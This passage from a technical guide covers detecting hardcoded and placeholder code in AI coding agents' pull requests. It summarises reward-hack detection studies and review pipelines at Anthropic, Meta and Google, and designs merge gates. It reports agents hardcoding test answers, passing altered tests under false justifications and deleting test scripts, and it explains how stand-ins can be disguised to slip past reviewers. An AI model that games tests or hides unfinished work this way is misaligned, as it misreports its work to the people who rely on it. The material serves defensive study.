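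Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so a solution without hardcoded answers could fail. Agents hardcoded answers far more often on these problems. Codex did so on 44.4% of them and 0.7% of the rest.

The judges read the problem and the final solution. A person then reviewed 27 cases, mostly ones that a judge or another check had flagged. The table shows each judge's errors on the 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code:

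| Judge | False alarms, 290 unambiguous | Misses, 290 unambiguous | False alarms, 18 ambiguous | Misses, 18 ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The judges agreed with the human reviewer much less often on ambiguous problems, where each made three or four errors across 18 solutions. The researchers consider nearly all of GPT-5's errors there debatable. Both of its misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case that the judge had not seen.

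The near-perfect scores on unambiguous problems rest on few cases. The researchers counted only 12 true positives in the 308 solutions, and their published rates imply that four were on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses half of such cases would still catch all four about 6% of the time. So the results can identify a poor judge, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but include too few cases to rank the good ones. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 overall, or 16.7%, and the 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from about 2% to 48%.

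The low rate of false alarms is better supported, since it comes from nearly 290 solutions. The miss rates are also less reliable because nobody reviewed most of the solutions that the automated checks had passed, so the count leaves out anything that got past every check.

Held-out tests were a less precise signal. Across all three agents, including Gemini CLI, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were legitimate solutions that were too slow or missed an edge case. The check for edited files flagged six of Gemini's runs, all of which had produced correct solutions. In five, Gemini had deleted the test script after passing.

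No hardcoded solution to an unambiguous problem passed the held-out tests, but three heuristic solutions by Claude Code did. A heuristic solution might calculate the answer properly for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Version D is more like these than like a hardcoded answer. The judges' prompt put heuristics in a separate, "potentially legitimate" category, so a team that copied the prompt would need to add that an invented formula counts as a substitution.

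### Why large changes are harder

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided the shortage of confirmed cases by changing tests to contradict the written task, so any solution that passed must have broken the specification. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating in 193 passing sessions on contest problems and 2,371 on tasks from real multi-file projects.

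The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems. On the larger tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In one of the missed cases, an agent had to stop the web framework Django from using outdated names for two database settings. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. The agent wrote code that did this and called it backward compatibility, and Opus 4 accepted the explanation. The code did support both names, but the new one should have taken precedence.

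A contest problem has a complete specification and a solution in one short file, so a branch that recognises a test input is easy to see. In a large project, the evidence may be in a file that the model hasn't read. Requests are also less exact, and real projects contain plenty of odd code written for good reasons, which makes excuses believable. The two sets of sessions may also have contained different kinds of cheating, so project size may not explain the whole gap.

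*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) similarly reports that review agents struggle more with ordinary bugs in large industry repositories. In those repositories, fewer bugs are visible in the diff, and finding them takes more knowledge of the business, more surrounding code or evidence from running the program. The same difficulty arises with Version F if a pull request uses a client that was already in the repository.

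### Comparing sessions side by side

Language models may detect reward hacks better when they can compare examples. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (January 2026) with TRACE, a set of 517 sessions between a user and a coding agent. The set covers 54 categories of reward hack, and 249 of the sessions contain no hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked whether they were realistic and whether they contained a hack.

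GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, scored 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when given several together. These are F1 scores averaged over hacked and honest sessions, although Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even split, so 45% is poor. Scores were low partly because models flagged too few sessions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

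Most of the gain in naming the type of hack came from increasing the group from one session to five, and increasing it to ten added little. Models also did better when most of the sessions in a group were honest, which is encouraging because most changes in most repositories probably are. A team could show a reviewer several attempts at the same task, so that version D appeared beside one that calls the carrier. But the TRACE sessions come from more than 37 engineering domains, so the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

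Models tended to dismiss degenerate implementations, including hardcoded values, as weak engineering. A more pointed prompt didn't stop this, although models that explicitly compared sessions caught more of these implementations. A reviewer can make the same mistake with version D by calling it "a simple first version" and suggesting better rounding. The question format makes this less likely because the reviewer has to judge whether the code fulfils the claim, not how good the code is.

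Models also treated a hack as acceptable when the user in the session had accepted the result or the agent had disclosed the hack. In a pull request, disclosure counts only if the people who decide on the merge see it.

When models were right, they usually quoted the suspicious code, worked out what it would do and compared it with a legitimate alternative.

### How late-2026 models perform

The judge models in these three benchmarks are now old. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models as reviewers and got very different results.

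*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of known bugs in pull requests. Opus 5 could list five findings for each pull request, and these covered 71.9% of the bugs. People caught 50%, but only because the benchmark was built so that half of its bugs had been found by people before the merge and half were discovered afterwards. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second. Together, Opus 5 and people found 82.1% of the bugs.

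*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* had each of ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review 1,090 wrong solutions and their correct counterparts, and make a single decision to accept or reject each solution. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The three OpenAI models accepted fewer wrong solutions but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models also wrote tests, but these distinguished the wrong solution from the correct one in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

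Much of the difference comes from the two tasks. A list of five findings counts as a success if one of them is the bug, even if the other four are wrong. The wrong solutions in the second study were also hard to detect, because the agents that wrote them had already judged them finished. Most had ordinary defects, although some left part of the request unimplemented or added code that nothing called. No study of these newer models appears to measure stand-ins separately.

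A team should use a model's specific suspicions, which someone can test by running the suggested input, but give little weight to approval such as "looks correct", which provides no input to test.

False alarms do fairly little harm if they go to an agent instead of a person. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* rejected correct work at random, and the code still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Repairing work that was actually wrong carried more risk. Giving agents a repair round after each failure raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of projects in which a working test later broke.

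### Whether the reviewer can share the author's model

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In it, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey had 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about their current reviews.

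People often review the code in addition to the model's self-review, since 82% of respondents said developers still read most or all AI-generated code before merging it. 74% also said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. Verifying flags removes false alarms, but it can't catch stand-ins the tool missed.

The main argument against using the same model as the reviewer is that it may repeat its mistake. If it interpreted "live rates" as "realistic rates" while writing version D, it may do so again during review. It might also favour code in its own style, a risk that *Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists for code judges.

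The evidence for such favouritism is weaker than it first looks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements didn't separate it from answer quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other models chose Claude's about 64% of the time. This gap disappeared once the researchers removed differences in style.

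The reviewer's ability seems to matter more than its family. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 contest problems and then review them. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a final program. The table shows how many of those programs were correct:

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
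|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so self-review can help. But when it reviewed solutions by Claude, the stronger programmer, the review fixed three and broke 13 that had been correct. However, the experiment measured repair, and a reviewer that only reported faults could not have broken working code.

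Some evidence favours using different models when a change gets two reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code and documentation by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. The same-model records also lack the raw output, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

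Using a reviewer model from a different developer doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, three leading models from different companies agreed with each other in 90.9% of cases.

A team that can afford only one review should use the most capable model it has, even if that model wrote the code. The reviewer should start in a new session with the request and the diff, so that it doesn't inherit the author's reasoning. If the team can afford a second review, a strong model from another developer is the better choice.

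### How developers respond to agents' comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest record of everyday use. It covers 54,713 review comments by three agents in 341 Python repositories. The projects had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

These rates are a weak measure of accuracy, because someone can resolve a comment just to clear it from the page, or fix the problem and leave the comment open. The researchers read 470 unresolved discussions. In 114, the developer had accepted the advice. In another 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the agent was wrong.

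The agents also commented on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, a category that includes missing functionality. For Copilot the share was 18.1%, and many of its other comments dealt with documentation or alternative designs. A high resolution rate can therefore come from easy suggestions. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor issues but didn't find a greater number of serious defects. A team looking for stand-ins may do better with a separate review that checks only for unmet claims, so that a missing call to the carrier isn't lost among many comments on naming.

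Developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, and 64.6% of those without it. For a suspected stand-in, replacement code can be risky because the reviewing model may not know how to reach the real service and may invent a way to do it. An input that makes the suspect code fail is equally concrete and doesn't add more unverified code.

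## Legitimate constants, intentional stubs and the decision to block a merge

Every check for placeholder, hardcoded or mock code also flags some code the team intended. For example, a function that always returns 9.99 is correct if the shop asked for a flat rate, but not if it asked for live rates. Before a check may block merges, the team needs a way to tell intended code from unfinished code and an estimate of how often the check will be wrong.

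### Code that only looks like a stand-in

| Kind | Example | Why it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration value | `FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 50.00` | The shop chose the amount |
| Protocol constant | `def default_port(): return 443` | The standard for encrypted web traffic fixes the number |
| Default method | `def surcharge(self, parcel): return 0` in the base class `Carrier` | Carriers that charge extra override it |
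| Null object, which does nothing on purpose | `def info(self, text): pass` in the class `NoLog` | Callers can log without checking whether logging is on |
| Disabled feature | `if not EXPRESS_ENABLED: return []` | The shop hasn't launched express delivery yet |
| Unneeded parameter | `def get_rate(self, weight_kg, postcode): return 0` in the class `StorePickup` | Collection is free, but every delivery method has to accept the same inputs |
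| Agreed skeleton | `def print_label(order): raise NotImplementedError` | The pull request's title says that it adds only an outline |
| Requested stub | `def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode): return 9.99` | The request was for a flat rate until the carrier's contract starts |

The last example is identical to version B of the shipping function. No analysis of the code can distinguish the two, because only the request differs. The reviewer therefore has to check whether somebody requested the behaviour or the author disclosed it. If it was requested, the code is right. If it was only disclosed, the team can decide whether to accept unfinished work. If it was neither, the reviewer should treat the code as a substitution.

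Reviewers can use the same question to catch stand-ins that look like the legitimate kinds. An agent could move the three prices in version D to a settings file, under names such as `BASE_RATE`, and the formula would then look like ordinary configuration. But a real setting has a source, such as a published tariff or a decision by the shop, and nobody at the shop chose 4.99. A disabled flag can also hide missing code, so if the description says "adds express delivery" and the flag is off, the reviewer should check whether there is working code behind it.

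The evidence that code is legitimate is often outside the diff. The override of a default method may be in another file, and the decision about a flat rate may be in an email. This also limits language models that review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers reported that incorrect AI feedback can come from missing knowledge of the project, and 28% attributed it to code or documents outside the pull request.

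### What false alarms cost

Substitutions are probably rare, so even a fairly accurate check can be wrong most of the time. The share of its alarms that are right is:

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of changes that contain a substitution, c is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the share of clean changes that it flags. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 changes contain a substitution and the check catches 80% of them:

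| | Flags 5% of clean changes | Flags 0.5% of clean changes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions caught | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| False alarms | 490 of 9,800 | 49 of 9,800 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 of 650, or 25% | 160 of 209, or 77% |

For 90% of alarms to be right, the check could flag only about 0.18% of clean changes, or one in 550. Adding checks makes this harder. If ten independent checks each flag 0.5% of clean changes, together they flag 4.9%, which is almost the 5% in the first column.

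The 2% and 80% are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the 2%. If only 0.5% of changes contained a substitution, 45% of the better check's flags would be correct, compared with 7% of the worse one's. A team can estimate its own rate by auditing a random sample of merged changes.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied alarms from a bug-finding tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent and reported in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that inspecting one alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that rate, the check that flags 5% of clean changes wastes about 30 to 60 minutes for each substitution it catches, and the other check wastes three to six minutes. Spending an hour to find an invented pricing formula is reasonable, but the greater danger is that people stop reading the alarms.

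### How many false alarms developers accept

Google has published the most explicit limits on false positives. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it. This includes a correct warning that nobody understands, but not an incorrect one that leads to a useful tidy-up. Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop the build and up to 10% in checks that only comment during code review.

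Each comment has a "Not useful" button and a "Please fix" button. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check exceeds 10%, the tools team turns the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times. One of the article's authors originally chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it seems to have worked.

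Developers don't always fix a warning, even when it is correct. During a company-wide week of bug fixing in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the tool FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%.

Timing may matter more than accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes Infer, a tool that first ran nightly on the whole Android codebase. Its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the findings to engineers, who fixed almost none. When the same analysis instead commented on changes under review, engineers fixed over 70% of the findings. Infer's developers thought that fewer than 20% of its findings were false, so engineers evidently tolerated a tool that might not have met Google's limit.

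Tencent's developers put up with far more false alarms. Of the 433 alarms that Du and colleagues collected, 328 (76%) were false, yet developers inspected them all because the company's review process requires it. People will work through a list of mostly false alarms if they have to, but most teams don't have a second group of reviewers to check that they did it properly. Google's two limits are a sensible starting point for a check on stand-ins, although all three companies were looking for ordinary bugs such as null pointers.

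A second, slower check can also screen the alarms before a person sees them. At Tencent, combining a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs, for at most 12 cents per alarm. If a second check removed as many false alarms about stand-ins without losing any real ones, the share of correct alarms in the first column of the table would rise from 25% to between 84% and 94%. Nobody has tested this, and deciding whether a constant is legitimate requires knowing what the request was, unlike checking for a null pointer.

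### Baselines for old findings

Like other checks, an AI reviewer should report only what the change introduces. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one of the reviewers in Anthropic's process spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

For a text search, looking only at added lines is enough. An analysis of whole functions needs a baseline, which is a saved list of the findings that existed when the team turned the check on. The gate then ignores anything on the list. Because line numbers shift, Infer matches findings by a hash of the type of bug and the parts of the message that don't depend on location. A check for constant returns could store the rule, the function's full name and the value:

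```text
constant-return  shop.shipping.quote_shipping  9.99
```

This entry still matches if the function moves down the file. If an agent changes the price to 12.99, the entry no longer matches, and the gate reports a new finding.

A baseline of existing findings can hide an old stub that the agent was asked to replace, as can a search of only the added lines. If the agent adds a carrier client but leaves `return 9.99` in place, the gate reports nothing because the stub is already in the baseline. The gate should therefore ignore the baseline for any function the agent was asked to change.

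For its strictest checks, Google fixes every existing case and then makes the check an error, so it doesn't need a baseline (a list of existing cases that the check ignores). That works when a tool can write the fix. Removing an old stub means building the missing feature, so most teams will need a baseline, and they should remove entries from it but never add any.

### Suppressions with a reason

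Legitimate code that will stay, such as free collection from the store, needs a permanent exception. A comment on the line can record it:

```python
def get_rate(self, weight_kg, postcode):  # stand-in-ok SHOP-388: collection is free
    return 0
```

The gate can reject any such comment that lacks an issue number or a reason. Without this rule, most dismissals go unexplained. In the GitHub projects that Cynthia and colleagues studied, only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments by AI reviewers had a reply.

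A script can check that each suppression has a reason, but an agent can write a convincing reason that is false. At Tencent, developers document why each dismissed alarm is false, and a second reviewer re-examines the code. A small team only needs someone other than the author to read each new suppression and confirm that its comment matches the issue it cites.

Closing an alarm's discussion thread is even weaker evidence of a repair. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a thread and showing that the fault was repaired. It cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but that figure doesn't show how many faults they repaired. If a finding came with an input that exposes the fault, the gate should rerun that input before marking the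 finding resolved.

### A register of declared stubs

Temporary stubs need a date as well as a reason. A team can list them in one file:

```yaml
- function: shop.shipping.quote_shipping
  behaviour: flat rate of 9.99 for every parcel
  issue: SHOP-412
  owner: pricing team
  expires: 2027-01-31
```

The check for constant returns skips functions on this list, and a short script reports the expired ones:

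```python
import datetime, sys, yaml

stubs = yaml.safe_load(open("stubs.yml")) or []
expired = [s for s in stubs if s["expires"] < datetime.date.today()]
for stub in expired:
    print(stub["function"], "has expired, see", stub["issue"])
if expired:
    sys.exit(1)
```

If this script ran on every pull request, one forgotten stub would block the whole team once it expired, including people who have never touched the shipping code. Somebody would extend the date without checking the stub. It is better to run the script before each release and on pull requests that change the listed function. Extending a date should require the owner's approval.

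The register also gives a reviewing model some of the project knowledge it lacks. In *Level Up!*, 46% of developers gave their AI reviewers access to code or documentation, and 55% used instructions specific to a repository or team.

A registered stub that nobody should call yet ought to raise an error. The flat rate can't do that, because customers will pay it. Its result should instead carry a label that the checkout page can show, as with the declared fallback for carrier failures.

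### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Two accounts from October 2026 show what happens when a team tries to move most of this work to machines. The first is by Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A change goes through these steps:

1. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the diff without the first one's context.
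2. On every pull request, the server repeats the automated tests and builds. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. Open findings from either review also block the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from no person, one or two. Some files always need a person.
5. A merge queue runs the checks again on the latest version of the main code.
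6. Employees use the change first, behind a flag, before a gradual release. If something breaks, the team can turn off the flag or undo the change.

The team wants most pull requests to need at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number merged had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The models and the review process both changed during those months, so the account can't show which helped. Reverts are also a poor measure of disguised placeholders, which can go unnoticed for months.

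Any automated gate needs limits. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and tells the author to rethink the change. The team turns every past incident into a test of the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts or model only if the score improves. Changes to billing code, the automatic updater and the files that configure the checks always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never replaces it.

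paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so votes between them aren't independent. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of them found a serious bug. But those 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of them were of a single pull request. Some of the bugs were also newer than Claude's review, and Claude itself judged which findings were real. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, which is well above Google's limit for comments, so a person or a test should confirm them before they block anything.

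Anthropic is more cautious with the review tool it sells, *Code Review*, whose findings neither approve nor block a pull request. That is the right default for a team that hasn't yet measured how often the findings are wrong on its code.

### How Meta selects low-risk changes

Meta's system, RADAR, also lets some changes merge without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. A model scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. For example, it can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

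The risk allowed in a change depends on who or what wrote it. Changes from automated tasks with a good record qualify if they are in the safer half of all changes. Changes from other automated sources must be in the safest 20%, and people's changes must by default be in the safest 5%. A task for Meta's coding agent remains eligible only if it has caused no incident in 60 days. A language model must then rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10 that everything in the change belongs to a safe category, such as formatting or removing dead code.

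Changes that went through RADAR had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Most of that gap probably comes from selecting the safest changes in the first place.

A stand-in might also get through because the list of safe categories includes "defensive programming additions". If an agent added version E's error handler to a working `quote_shipping`, a model could easily classify it as one, although the handler replaces every failed quote with 9.99. A team that copies the list should exclude any handler that returns a value.

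### Huston's machine gate

In the second account from October, *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate Huston (2026) describes having Claude collect 4,176 review comments and summaries by twelve reviewers on one open-source team and turn the recurring complaints into 57 checks. Of these, 26 were for linters and scripts, 12 for an AI reviewer's judgement, 11 for style and 8 for tests. Claude also set aside 16 norms that authors had disputed at least once, and advised against enforcing them automatically.

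Agents then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests. More than half would have failed at least one check. The agents found about 700 issues in total, and 71% of them had not been raised by people or review bots. Reviewers had raised 75% of the issues that needed judgement, but only 14% of the missing tests and 10% of the problems that a linter or script could find.

There is little sign that the missed issues did any harm, which weakens the case for a gate. Claude could trace 345 of them through later changes, and later fixes touched the same lines in 20 cases. About 17 would be expected at the rate for other new code in the same pull requests. Only about half of the 20 fixed anything that the check had described.

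The follow-up lasted only 2 to 42 days, too short to reveal a fault like version D. The agents also simulated the linter checks instead of running them, and they had access to the review history, which probably made human reviewers look better on questions of judgement. Even so, people would soon stop trusting a gate that blocks half of all pull requests over issues that rarely lead to a fix. A team can repeat the exercise by running its own checks for stand-ins on old pull requests and following the flagged functions for several months. It can then let a check block merges only if its findings often led to a fix.

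### Which checks block and who may overrule them

A check can block a merge if it is almost never wrong or if its failure shows the fault directly. A check for test code imported into production meets the first condition. A test that catches a program still printing a price with the network blocked meets the second, unless the program stores recent quotes. Checks for placeholder markers and constant returns meet neither, so they should only prompt a question to the author. A language model's finding is only advice until someone runs the suggested input and sees the wrong result, which is then a reason to block the merge.

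Slow checks are worth running only on risky changes, but the gate shouldn't identify those from the diff alone. A rule that runs the integration tests only when a diff contains network code could skip version D, which never makes a network call. The choice has to depend on the task that was assigned, and whoever asked for live rates can label that task "outside service" before the agent starts.

The person who made the request should decide whether the delivered behaviour is acceptable, since only that person knows what they meant by "live rates". The owner of a check decides whether the check was wrong. Neither the agent nor the developer who ran it should be able to overrule a failed check alone. If the sandbox is down, whoever is on call can postpone the check but not cancel it.

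Each overruling should leave a reason. If people overrule a blocking check in more than one case in ten, the team can demote it to advice until somebody improves it, a looser version of Google's rule. New checks can start without blocking. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a tool with an "observe mode" for this, which shows what a policy would have decided. A rule for the shop could look like this:

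```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Prices and the gate's own files take two people."
    paths: ["shop/shipping.py", "shop/clients.py", "stubs.yml", ".claude/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The tool reads its policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to it. A baseline and a stub register need the same protection.

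The documentation also lists ways a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. The author can count toward the required number of people, so the author alone may satisfy a rule that requires one person. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can count. The check also doesn't block a merge until someone marks it as required in GitHub's settings.

### A gate for the shipping change

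For the pull request "quote shipping from the carrier's live rates", a reasonable gate would run these checks in order, with the cheap ones first:

| Check | Runs on | Effect | Versions it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, linter and the two visible tests | Every change | Blocks | A, B |
| Import rule and search of the built package | Every change | Blocks | F, if its fake is in the test folder |
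| Markers, constant returns and literals shared with the tests | Every change | Author must answer | A, B, C, E |
| Language model compares the request with the code | Every change | Advises until someone reproduces the fault | Possibly C, D, E, F |
| Test with a random carrier price | Tasks labelled "outside service" | Blocks | A, B, C, D |
| Quote with the network blocked, with and without a key | Tasks labelled "outside service" | Blocks | A, B, C, D, E, F |
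| Price change in the carrier's sandbox | Tasks labelled "outside service" | Blocks unless the sandbox is down | A, B, C, D |
| A person other than the author reads the list of claims | Tasks labelled "outside service" | Decides | Depends on the reader |

Version G passes every automated check unless the language model raises a false alarm. The blocked-network check detects all six faulty versions, but the gate still needs a test that changes the carrier's price, to catch a function that contacts the carrier and ignores the response.

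If the shop had asked for a flat rate of 9.99 instead, nobody would have labelled the task "outside service", and the last four checks wouldn't run. The check for constant returns would still flag the function. The author would then add the function to the register with an issue number and an expiry date, and the pull request could merge.
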